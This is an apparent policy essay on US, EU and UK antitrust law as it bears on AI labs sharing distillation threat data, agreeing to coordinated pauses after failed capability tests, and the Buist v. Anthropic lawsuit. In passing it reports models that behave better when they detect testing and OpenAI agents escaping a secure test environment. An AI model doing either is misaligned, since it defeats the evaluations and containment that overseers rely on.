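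The ban on boycotts also complicates matters for companies that want to stop distillation. They could clearly share a list of suspicious accounts, but if they agreed to refuse those accounts, they might be boycotting a customer, which the information exemption excludes. They would then have to rely on the exemption for agreed limits, which has no list of forbidden conduct, and notify the Justice Department first. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, lists Google and the advocacy group Encode AI among the bill's supporters. It mentions advance notice for "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and limits.

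### The 2015 model and the defense bill

The sponsors modeled the bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. For the same reasons, companies had hesitated to share information about hackers, and in 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that antitrust was not a roadblock to legitimate sharing. Congress then specified in the 2015 act that private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat information for cybersecurity purposes. An article in Just Security argues that the act made the law far clearer, though it may not have changed much about what was permitted.

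The 2015 Act is narrower than the AI bill because it forbids companies from exchanging customer lists and information about future competitive planning, both of which the AI bill leaves off its list of forbidden exchanges. The omission makes sense, because labs need to discuss customers to catch distillers and future plans to agree on a delay. But these are also the exchanges that an antitrust enforcer would most want to prevent. The 2015 Act protects companies better in court, since it requires judges to promptly dismiss any suit over sharing that meets its conditions.

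The legal protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act did not by itself produce much sharing through the government. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators passing through the department's automated exchange fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. The protection has also been unreliable. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025, Congress revived it that November, and a further extension ran only to September 30, 2026, so protecting any later sharing requires another renewal. Around the middle of 2026, Roll Call reported that objections to the department's cybersecurity agency were helping to hold up a long-term renewal, and that a draft House bill on AI would extend the Act through fiscal 2035.

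The AI exemption's sponsors first tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Representative Bob Latta offered a version in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), and Schiff and Banks offered another in the Senate on July 13. The Senate version, in the Congressional Record (2026), covered exchanging information to coordinate a delay. The bill Schiff and Banks introduced on July 23 goes further and also covers the agreement to delay. The earlier texts also let the Attorney General remove the immunity by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive. Under the July 23 bill a court would decide, which better protects labs from a hostile administration but leaves the public less protected if the court is careless.

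The attempt to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defense bill did not produce a law. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reproduced by Sen. Jim Banks's office, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the bill on July 14 over the Iran war and the bill's cost. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, before negotiations, but described the effort as already in the past. Congress was still fighting over other parts of the bill in mid-November, Ioanes (2026) reported in *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*.

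### Whether blocking distillation is about safety

Distillation can spread dangerous abilities without the safeguards. A lab that sells access to its model can monitor requests and refuse the dangerous ones. If a Chinese company distills the model and publishes the result with open weights, nobody can monitor its users, and any of them can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. Even a short delay before such a model appears gives defenders time to repair their software. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by six to ten months in 2025 and by four to seven in mid-2026. Its figures confirm that the gap narrowed but don't show whether distillation was a cause.

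Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, found strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but thought distillation was far from the only factor in their progress. The less distillation contributes, the fewer months of safety the labs gain by blocking it.

The labs' commercial interest in blocking distillation is much easier to see than the safety benefit, because cheaper rivals hold down the leaders' prices. Competition authorities would normally welcome those rivals. A distilled model that writes better advertisements takes revenue from OpenAI without endangering anyone. Blocking distillation therefore serves both safety and the labs' profits, and the balance depends on which abilities the labs protect. Joint work to stop the copying of skills in hacking or virology has a strong safety case, but joint work to protect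 everything a chatbot can do mostly defends the labs' business.

The July bill draws this line for its first covered risk but not for its last. The first includes distillation by a hostile country only if the distillation significantly threatens national security. The last, unauthorized access, has no such condition when the access benefits a hostile country, and it includes systematic querying meant to copy a model's abilities. American labs could thus cooperate to keep a Chinese company from copying a model's skill at writing advertisements. The clause would cover an American start-up doing the same only if the copying created one of the listed dangers, and Congress could apply the same limit to Chinese companies.

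## Agreements to slow or pause AI development

In a coordinated pause, several labs agree to stop or slow their own development under stated conditions. Unlike joint action against distillers, which would restrain outsiders, a pause makes the labs' own customers wait longer for better models. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that such a pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

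Felstead was responding to an essay by the Anthropic Institute about AI systems that could design and build their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. It saw little point in pausing alone, because that would only put another lab in the lead. METR has found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete by itself doubles roughly every four months. A lab that paused for four months while its rivals continued would therefore fall about one doubling behind.

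In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on existential risks from technology, published an open letter calling on every lab to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

### From a failed test to a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme in 2023, which they called coordinated pausing. It replaces a general halt with one that starts when a model fails a test:

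1. Labs test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. The developer notifies the other labs.
4. The other labs pause work on similar models.
5. The labs investigate the dangerous capability and find a way to remove it or guard against it.
6. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the labs defined in advance.

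The fourth step serves two purposes. Similar models probably have similar abilities, so it would be reckless for a second lab to continue after another lab's model has failed. The step also keeps the lab whose model failed from falling behind its competitors, which makes that lab much more willing to run an honest test and report the result. An antitrust lawyer could comfortably defend the first purpose in court, but the second amounts to a promise among competitors not to take each other's customers while one of them is in trouble.

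Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or hire the same auditor and pause based on its test results. Under the fourth, a law would require the tests and the pauses, and labs that only obey a law are not conspiring with each other.

### Three labs and one failed test

In a hypothetical case, Alder, Birch and Cedar are the only frontier labs. Alder tests a new model and finds that it can coach an untrained person through a difficult step in growing a dangerous virus. Birch is halfway through training a model of about the same size. Cedar has finished training one that size and plans to release it next week.

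Under voluntary pausing, Alder stops work and publishes the result. Reporters and legislators ask the other two labs what they will do. Birch stops because its directors don't want to be blamed for an epidemic, and Cedar releases its model on schedule. A court would find no violation of section 1, since the labs made no agreement. The same would be true if Cedar had stopped too, provided that each lab decided for itself. The public is hardly safer, because Cedar's model was the only one ready to sell and it is now on the market.

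The legal answer changes if Birch's chief executive calls Cedar's and offers to hold back for as long as Cedar does, and Cedar then holds back. A jury could infer an agreement from that call. Even an offer that nobody accepts carries some risk, because the FTC can act against an invitation to collude under its own statute. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, told stock analysts on a call the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only major rival. The FTC brought a complaint over those remarks, and Valassis settled in 2006. The case is probably relevant to chief executives who publish essays about what they would do if their competitors did the same.

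Now suppose the three labs had signed a formal agreement a year earlier. Alder must tell the others about the failure within two days, and Birch and Cedar must stop work on comparable models until all three are satisfied with a fix, which takes three months. Cedar's model might have passed the test, but Cedar has to stop work before anyone checks. Its customers wait three months for a product that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

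A court would probably see this as an output restriction by the only three sellers in the market. It might condemn the agreement per se, or take a "quick look", presuming harm from the nature of the agreement and asking the defendants to justify it straight away. A full rule-of-reason trial is possible, since no court has considered anything quite like this, but the labs could not count on one.

With a shared auditor, each lab signs a contract with the auditor but not with the other labs. The auditor runs the tests and tells labs when to stop. Felstead considers this more defensible than a formal agreement among the labs, but notes that if Alder's failed test also stops Birch and Cedar, the separate contracts have the same effect as a joint one. Courts can treat such contracts as a single agreement. In the 1990s Toys "R" Us got toy makers to stop selling their best products to discount warehouse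 clubs, and each maker went along on the understanding that its competitors would too. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the makers had in effect agreed with each other.

The auditor's contracts could be narrower. If Alder's model failed, the auditor would run the same test on Birch's and Cedar's models within two weeks and stop only those that also failed. If Birch's failed and Cedar's passed, Cedar could sell its model after the two-week delay, and the other two labs would have a strong reason to fix theirs. A court would very likely apply the rule of reason, because this arrangement resembles the safety certification that many industries already use. The labs would still have promised not to sell uncertified models, but a lab whose model passed could sell it even if another lab's model had failed.

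The narrower contract is weaker on safety. Alder now has something to lose by reporting a failure, as it would in any race, and a lab that expects to fail may not sign. The contract also relies on the tests to find the danger. If Cedar's model has the same ability but hides it, the narrower contract allows a release that the broad one would have prevented.

### Why a credible pause is easy to prove

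Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It also wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped. These requirements are sensible, but they closely resemble the evidence a prosecutor would look for in a price-fixing case.

Economists have long explained cartels by how their members agree on terms, detect cheating, and punish it. A pause on AI development has to do the same things, and each adds to its antitrust risk. No lab will pause without a commitment from the others, and that commitment supplies the agreement that section 1 requires. A lab that reports a failed test is telling a competitor about an unreleased product. Verification means that rivals, or someone working for them, inspect each other's training runs, and penalties for leaving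 show that the parties meant to be bound. Felstead calls this the "real quagmire", and it's hard to see how drafting alone could avoid it. Leaving out the penalties and keeping the terms loose would make the pause legally safer but also easier to abandon.

The more of the market a pause covers, the greater its antitrust risk. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff usually has to show that the defendants have enough of the market to harm competition. If Alder and Birch pause and Cedar doesn't, the suit is weak because customers can switch to Cedar. But the pause then achieves very little, since the least cautious lab is still working. A pause by every frontier lab is much better for safety, but it leaves customers with no other frontier lab to switch to.

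Labs can get part of the benefit of an agreement without making one. If each published its test results, disclosed how much computing power it was using for training, and adopted its own rule about when to stop, its rivals could watch and respond. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this kind of visibility can sustain restraint among firms that promise each other nothing. But the rule has to be the lab's own, such as stopping if its model fails a test. A promise to stop if rivals do, which is the form Anthropic's statement took, starts to look like an offer.

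### Safety as a defense

An often-quoted warning about output restrictions comes from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which governs American college sports, limited how many football games could be televised and how often any one team could appear. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia wanted to sell more of their games. The Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

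The Court then declined to apply the per se rule to the NCAA, because competing teams have to agree on the rules, the size of the field and who is eligible before they have a game to sell. The Court still found the television plan unlawful under the rule of reason, because it reduced the number of games viewers could watch and raised prices.

AI labs would have difficulty using the part of the opinion that helped the NCAA, because Alder can build and sell a chatbot without any help from Birch. The labs could argue that they need common tests, as teams need common rules. That seems right, but the argument does not obviously extend to an agreement about when to pause development.

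*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger obstacle, because it concerns safety directly. The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, and that bad engineering kills people. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good for buyers, and that defendants could not ask a judge to decide otherwise for their industry. It added that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

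The decision limits how much the labs would gain from being judged under the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. The labs would get a trial, and the plaintiff would have to prove harm to competition, but they would not necessarily win by proving that the pause made the world safer. The Court took the same position in 2021, in another case against the NCAA, when it said that a defendant who wants special treatment because of its social importance should ask Congress.

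The labs have three arguments that AI is different. One is that most of the harm would fall on people outside the market. In the hypothetical slowdown above, ten million subscribers lost $240 million in value. If the same slowdown also removed a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost other people $500 billion, the expected saving would be $500 million, more than twice the subscribers' loss. A court that counted only effects within the market would leave that saving out. Felstead thinks a court might treat a pause more charitably because the risks are catastrophic and fall on people outside any transaction.

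This argument is good economics, but I doubt it distinguishes the engineers' case. Most people who drive across a bridge did not hire its engineer, and the society's argument was explicitly about public safety. The labs would have to rely on the scale of the harm and the fact that no lab could pay for it afterward. The Court did not say in its 1978 opinion that scale matters. A judge faced with evidence of a real and imminent danger might still be reluctant to order companies to race.

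A second argument is that a pause triggered by a failed test is narrower than the engineers' ban, which applied to every project, however simple. Such a pause applies only when somebody has found a specific danger, and it ends when the labs fix it. That makes it look like the "narrowly tailored" cooperation that existing law can already recognize, according to one of two answers the U.S. Chamber of Commerce offered its experts to choose from.

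Tailoring helps only if the tests are good and the labs apply them honestly. If the labs choose the threshold, they can set it so that their own models pass and a newcomer's fails. Some models can tell when they are being tested and behave better, so a pass doesn't prove much. A plaintiff would also ask why the labs need an agreement when each could refuse to release a model that failed. The reason is that each fears losing customers to the others, which the law treats as competition working properly.

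The labs' third argument is that a pause would benefit competition itself, which is a defense the rules allow. They would say that companies won't buy agents that might attack strangers' computers, and that a disaster could lead governments to shut down the whole industry, so a short pause now might mean more AI for customers later. I would expect the labs' lawyers to lead with this argument, since a court can weigh it without revisiting the engineers' case. But it rests on a forecast, and a plaintiff can point out that customers kept buying AI after the attack on Hugging Face.

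AI developers who agreed to slow down would gain little by arguing that their industry is new. In 1982, Arizona doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued before the Supreme Court that courts had too little experience of medicine to apply the per se rule. The Court replied that the rule does not need a new justification for each industry.

European law gives companies more opportunity to defend a pause. In 2008 the EU's highest court considered a plan by Ireland's main beef processors to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter. It held that the plan restricted competition by object, even though the processors said they were rescuing an industry in crisis. Companies may still try to justify such an agreement by its benefits under Article 101(3), and the labs could do the same for a pause.

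### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, 2026, subscribers sued, asking a court to apply this law to the labs' own statements. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) describes the case, *Buist v. Anthropic, PBC*. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The plaintiffs make a single claim under section 1 and want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

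This complaint alleges that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", whereas price-fixing complaints usually describe secret meetings. Stan notes that it cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses and doesn't claim that the executives' safety concerns are fake. It doesn't need to make that claim, because good motives don't excuse an unlawful agreement.

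According to the complaint, Amodei's September 12 essay, which called for coordination across the industry, was the offer. Elon Musk answered within about an hour that "Dario is right". Altman wrote in support of pacing and said that OpenAI would carry out the plan's first step. Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. Two days later, the complaint says, Altman added that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" and that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption.

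On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and said it saw no need for an antitrust waiver (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July. The plaintiffs treat the talk of waivers as evidence that the executives knew they were taking a legal risk. That seems harsh on Amodei, who had publicly asked the government for permission, and punishing people for asking would encourage them to keep quiet.

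The plaintiffs first have to get past a motion to dismiss, if the companies file one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet subscribers alleged that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court threw the case out because a complaint has to contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and each company might have stayed out for its own reasons. The complaint failed even though it quoted a chief executive saying publicly that moving into a rival's territory might bring in quick money but wouldn't be right.

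The *Buist* plaintiffs have more than that, since one executive proposed coordination by name and others endorsed it within hours. But endorsing an essay isn't the same as promising to follow it. Altman committed firmly only to the first step, which puts outside evaluators inside the labs and doesn't slow anyone down. Musk committed to nothing specific, and Lehane did not name SpaceXAI among the companies in the talks. Much of what Amodei wanted also required legislation, and the plaintiffs accept that the labs may lobby for that together. According to Huamani, they object only to the "shortcut" of slowing down collectively, not to a company that slows down on its own.

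The talks between the labs are therefore the plaintiffs' best evidence, but also the part of the case they know least about. The case is weak if the participants discussed how to test for dangerous capabilities, but it could be very strong if they discussed when to train the next models. If a judge let the suit proceed, the plaintiffs could probably demand minutes and messages, and the companies may worry about that more than the verdict.

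The plaintiffs would also have to prove an injury. They argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements, so slower improvement at the same price is a hidden price increase. The theory is reasonable, because antitrust law protects quality. But the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that development takes months and that the effect has not yet reached any product. To measure the damages, an economist would have to estimate how quickly Claude or Gemini would have improved without the alleged agreement. An injunction against a future slowdown requires only a threatened injury, so it looks like the more realistic goal.

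Slowdowns since September won't by themselves settle whether the companies agreed to slow down. Anthropic has put off training its next model until at least January. A week after the suit, OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment, according to a headline carried by Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Each company had its own reason, and the plaintiffs would need to show that each also had a promise from the others.

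As of October 3, the plaintiffs had served all four companies, and none had responded. OpenAI's response was due on October 14 and the other three companies' on October 15. No judge had certified a class of subscribers, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins had scheduled the first case conference for December 23.

### The carmakers who agreed to do more

Companies have already faced an antitrust inquiry for accepting stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California's air regulator to cut the average greenhouse gas emissions of their new cars by about 3.7 percent a year through the 2026 models. The first Trump administration was planning to weaken the national standards, and the president attacked the deal on Twitter. At the end of August the Justice Department's Antitrust Division wrote to the four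 companies to ask whether they had broken the law by agreeing with each other.

The Justice Department had some reason to ask whether the four automakers had colluded, because they had accepted the same costly emissions limit at the same time, and cleaner cars can be more expensive. Makan Delrahim, who ran the department's Antitrust Division, argued in a newspaper column that popular goals don't excuse collusion. But if each company had dealt with California separately, there was no agreement between competitors to investigate. The four also sold only about 30 percent of new cars in the United States, so customers who wanted a cheaper, dirtier car could easily find one.

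The department closed the inquiry in February 2020 without bringing a case, so no court ruled on the arrangement. In June, John Elias, a career official in the division, told a House committee that the division's political leaders had ordered the investigation the day after the president's tweets. In August, the carmakers and Volvo each signed a separate binding agreement with California.

The carmakers' separate contracts are a reasonable model for labs that want to accept a state's safety standards without promising each other anything. They are less useful for a pause, because the California deal did not limit how many cars Ford could sell or when it could release new ones.

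## Antitrust exemptions, agency guidance and other legal routes

Labs that want to pause together have to make commitments to each other, whereas Ford and Honda could each sign a separate contract with California. Some labs have therefore asked the US government for permission. Yildirim reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026) that Amodei's September essay called on the government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. According to Stan, Amodei thought that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.

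OpenAI said it would not wait for one. The two companies may have different talks in mind, since discussing testing carries far less legal risk than discussing when to train the next model.

No federal agency has a general power to suspend the Sherman Act, so the word "waiver" is slightly misleading. The Justice Department and the FTC can say that they don't intend to sue, but only Congress can remove the liability, either directly or through a procedure it has created for the purpose. The subscribers in *Buist* argue that no waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption, and that no agency has compelled the companies to cooperate.

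An antitrust waiver also differs from a general exemption from liability. An antitrust waiver would protect the labs from suits by subscribers who got a worse chatbot because of an agreed slowdown. A general exemption would also protect them from a suit by a hospital whose computers an AI agent had attacked. Amodei's was an antitrust waiver, so the hospital could still sue, and the threat of that suit gives a lab a reason to be careful.

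### How officials replied

Ferguson's answer as FTC chair was hostile, though he didn't name Anthropic and said that President Trump would set the government's AI policy. Godoy reports that he said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. His objection is strongest against that combination, and most of it wouldn't apply to a lab that asked only for clearer guidance.

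The request seems to have grown after September. Amodei had described a narrow waiver for conversations, but in October Law360 reported that AI companies were seeking a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's "moat-digging" reply addressed this broader request. The senior American official who said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations was much more open, and that position doesn't rule out approving a modest plan.

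### The routes compared

AI labs may not need an antitrust exemption for much of the safety work they want to do together. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that they have more room for this work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

| Route | Conduct it covers | Who supervises | Private and state suits | Speed |
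|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | One proposed arrangement | The agency that answers | Can go ahead | Usually months |
| Guidelines on collaboration | Broad types of cooperation | Nobody in particular | Can go ahead | Slow to write, instant to use |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research, testing and some standard-setting | Nobody, after a notice | Can go ahead, for single damages | Days or weeks |
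| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | Agreements that serve national defense | A federal sponsor, with the Attorney General and the FTC | Companies get a defense | About five months in 2020 |
| New statute | Whatever Congress chooses | Whoever Congress chooses | Congress can bar them | Often years |

**Letters and opinions.** The Justice Department can decline to answer a request for a business review letter, and it normally publishes the request and its reply. The FTC's advisory opinions work similarly but add a protection when the commissioners themselves approve a plan. If they later change their minds, the FTC won't pursue a company for what it did in good faith before they told it to stop. An opinion from the FTC's staff doesn't bind the commissioners.

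A Justice Department letter from July 2020 is a reasonable model for AI labs. Eli Lilly and five other companies wanted to share information about factories, capacity and raw materials to make COVID-19 antibody treatments faster. The department said it would not challenge the plan, under which the companies would not exchange prices or production costs. Early in the pandemic, the department and the Federal Trade Commission had promised to answer such requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information, so the usual wait of several months partly reflects the agencies' priorities.

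Labs could submit a contract of the narrower kind described earlier, in which a shared auditor retests every lab's model after one fails and holds back only the models that also fail. Submitting a general intention to slow down seems harder, since the department reviews specific plans. OpenAI's charter has this problem. In it, the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to consent to the help, which would create an agreement between the two companies. The charter defines neither "safety-conscious" nor "close", so a government lawyer would have nothing definite to approve.

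From 2000 to December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines set out two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the affected market. The other covered joint research if at least three independent rivals outside the project had the means and incentive to do similar work.

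The leading labs would not have qualified for either zone. Together they hold far more than 20 percent of the market for frontier models, and if four of them formed a project, it would be hard to name three comparable rivals outside it. Restoring the old text would therefore do little for them. New guidelines would need a provision specifically for safety work, with conditions suited to a market with very few sellers.

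The agencies justified the withdrawal by saying that the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and ignored later developments in the law. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, so he can consistently distrust an exemption and still want to tell companies what they may do. On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry on new guidance, and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on AI safety in mid-November.

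The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, welcomed the inquiry and told the agencies that collaboration in AI can make markets more competitive. It said the agencies should ask whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers by restricting output, coordinating prices, excluding rivals or suppressing innovation. That standard favors joint testing but not a pause, which restricts output and slows innovation on purpose, so even guidelines written by the labs' allies might not allow a pause.

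Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) in 1984 because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging joint research. It later extended the act to joint production and standard-setting. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the two agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins under federal or state antitrust law can recover only actual damages. In the hypothetical slowdown described earlier, that would cut the award from $720 million to $240 million.

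This is the fastest formal route because the agencies don't have to approve the venture. Two labs that built a shared test for biological risks could sign an agreement and file their notice in the same week. Felstead thinks that well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, since the act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, perhaps because they feared how regulators would view a test on unreleased ones. A filing under this act would reduce the financial risk of testing unreleased models.

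A pause wouldn't qualify, because Congress excluded agreements that restrict the marketing of products or, with narrow exceptions, the partners' participation in other research. Labs might instead set up a standards body to decide when a model is safe. The act protects standards bodies from triple damages, but generally not the companies that sit on their committees and stand to gain from the standard. Congress presumably had cases like the steel-conduit makers' packed meeting in mind.

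Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may be the most interesting route because it already protects companies against antitrust suits by private plaintiffs and state attorneys general. It lets the president, or an official acting for the president, invite competitors to make a voluntary agreement when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. In August 2020, about five months after President Trump delegated the power, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let health-care companies coordinate the supply of protective equipment and other medical goods.

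The government supervises these agreements. A federal official chairs the meetings and keeps a transcript, and the Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose. An agreement expires after a fixed period unless the government renews it. A company that follows the agreement has a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, unless it acted in order to break the antitrust laws.

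These conditions address several of the critics' complaints about private agreements among labs. Karpf's worry that the companies would write their own limits is weaker when a government official chairs the meeting. The White House accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on new standards, and a president could protect those meetings by holding them under section 708.

A slowdown may not count as helping to provide for the national defense. The government has mostly used section 708 to get more of something, such as masks or cargo ships. A president could reasonably find that a swarm of AI agents attacking the internet threatens national security, but officials who think the main threat is China would resist calling a pause a defense measure. An administration that calls the labs' request an attempt to shut out competitors is unlikely to use section 708, and the labs can't start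 the process without the administration.

### What Felstead would change

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes adapting these tools. The agencies would reissue their guidelines with explicit safe harbors for safety research and invite labs to request business reviews, though the reviews would be more onerous. Congress could also use the 2015 cybersecurity act as a template and exempt the exchange of information about frontier-model risks from antitrust law, as the July 2026 threat-sharing bill would.

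Felstead's proposal, the most original, would amend the NCRPA to permit output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. Restrictions would be allowed only in response to a specific trigger, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous ability. This would suit a pause after a failed test much better than a general slowdown, which has no such trigger.

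The amendment may not go far enough to do what Felstead wants, because courts would still judge a venture under the act by its effects on competition. If Congress only added pauses to the act, the labs would be sure of the rule of reason and single damages, but a judge could still apply *Professional Engineers* and refuse to count the lives that a pause might save. Congress would also have to specify that a reduction in catastrophic risk counts as a benefit, including when it goes to people who aren't the labs' customers. That clause would change antitrust law more than the rest of the amendment.

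Felstead's proposed safe harbors would also not protect agreements on price, and they should not, because a lab that needs more money for safety can raise its own prices. Labs might argue that they need to agree on a minimum price for their safest models to pay for safety research. Felstead (2025) warns that a court could condemn such an agreement per se, however good the motive.

### What the antitrust experts prefer

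In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel of antitrust experts whether labs that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities need special protection. Most panelists opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful.

Several of those who wanted guidance recommended business review letters, and one stressed the need for prompt answers. Another wrote "please, no exemption" because Congress would be unlikely to produce a coherent rule, but also wished they had more confidence in today's agencies. An expert who preferred guidance to legislation argued that agencies can amend or withdraw outdated guidance, while a bad statute tends to remain in force.

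The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a lab's lawyer would see the same feature as a defect. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines without replacing them, weeks before a change of administration, and a later administration could withdraw whatever guidance a lab had relied on. Guidance therefore works well for joint tests, where the legal risk is small and companies mainly need reassurance. It would be a poor basis for a pause, where the risk is large and the plaintiffs who matter most aren't bound by it.

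One of the experts who rejected any exemption thought that the major developers had already shown that they don't put safety first, and that the best policy was to avoid the problem by regulating AI in advance. Another, who also saw no need for an exemption, conceded that some useful cooperation might never happen without one, but suggested that a standards body could arrange much of it under existing law. Hardly any of the experts wanted Congress to write a special exemption. That is some evidence of informed opinion, but the question didn't ask them to assume that the risk of catastrophe is high. An expert who believed Amodei's forecast of a dangerous swarm within a year might accept a clumsy statute.

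### How exemptions have worked before

American trucking is a good test of Ferguson's fear because it combined entry rules with an antitrust exemption for decades. From 1935, a new trucking company needed the Interstate Commerce Commission's permission to serve a route, and existing companies could object. In 1948 Congress overrode President Truman's veto and exempted "rate bureaus", in which competing carriers set rates together, from antitrust law as long as the Commission approved their agreements.

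In the 1950s courts ruled that dressed poultry counted as an agricultural product, which unintentionally exempted the trucks carrying it from most of the Commission's control. The Department of Agriculture found that rates for hauling it then dropped by about a third. The cargo and the roads had not changed, so most of the drop probably came from competition. In 1980 Congress made entry much easier and restricted collective rate-setting, and the number of licensed carriers more than doubled within ten years.

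The truckers had also argued that competition on price would make the roads less safe by putting worn-out trucks and exhausted drivers on them. Fatal truck crashes per mile fell during the 1980s, though partly because of better vehicles and more roadside inspections.

The comparison is imperfect, since truckers agreed on prices and the labs want to agree on tests and pace. But AI model prices have fallen quickly because rivals keep releasing better and cheaper models, and a common pace would slow those releases. Shippers also overpaid for more than thirty years even though the Commission supervised the trucking exemption and could reject any rate agreement. If Congress does exempt an AI pause, the exemption should probably expire after a year or two, so that the labs have to prove again that they need it, which the truckers never had to do.

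### Europe and Britain

An exemption from American law would not protect the labs in Europe, where officials would judge a safety agreement under European rules. The closest guidance is on sustainability, which the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors define broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure. The labs could therefore at least argue that it also includes preventing an AI disaster.

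The guidelines include a safe harbor for shared sustainability standards. The standard must be open to every competitor, and nobody may force a company to join. Members must stay free to exceed the standard, and they may exchange only the sensitive information necessary for it. Outsiders must also have fair access to the result. Finally, either the members must hold no more than 20 percent of the market or the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. A common set of safety tests could meet all these conditions. A pause would fail the last one, because the leading labs hold much more than 20 percent of the market and their customers would get worse models than they otherwise would.

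The labs could still defend a pause under Article 101(3), but the Commission's way of counting benefits would weaken their case. Suppose the slowdown in the earlier example took place in the EU, so that ten million subscribers lose $240 million and a population of 450 million gains $500 million from the smaller chance of disaster. The subscribers are about 2 percent of the population, so their share of the gain is about $11 million. The Commission requires the benefits to a product's buyers to make up for the harm to those buyers, so the pause fails by a wide margin even though society gains more than it loses.

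Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses a more generous method, but only for climate change. Its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements lets companies that cooperate to cut greenhouse gases count the benefits to all British consumers, not just those who buy the product. The same pause would pass under that method, because its $500 million in benefits would exceed its $240 million in costs. The CMA justifies the method by arguing that climate change is an exceptional threat that harms everyone, and someone who believes the forecasts about AI could make nearly the same case for catastrophic AI risk. The CMA would first have to extend its guidance, which doesn't cover agreements with wider social aims.

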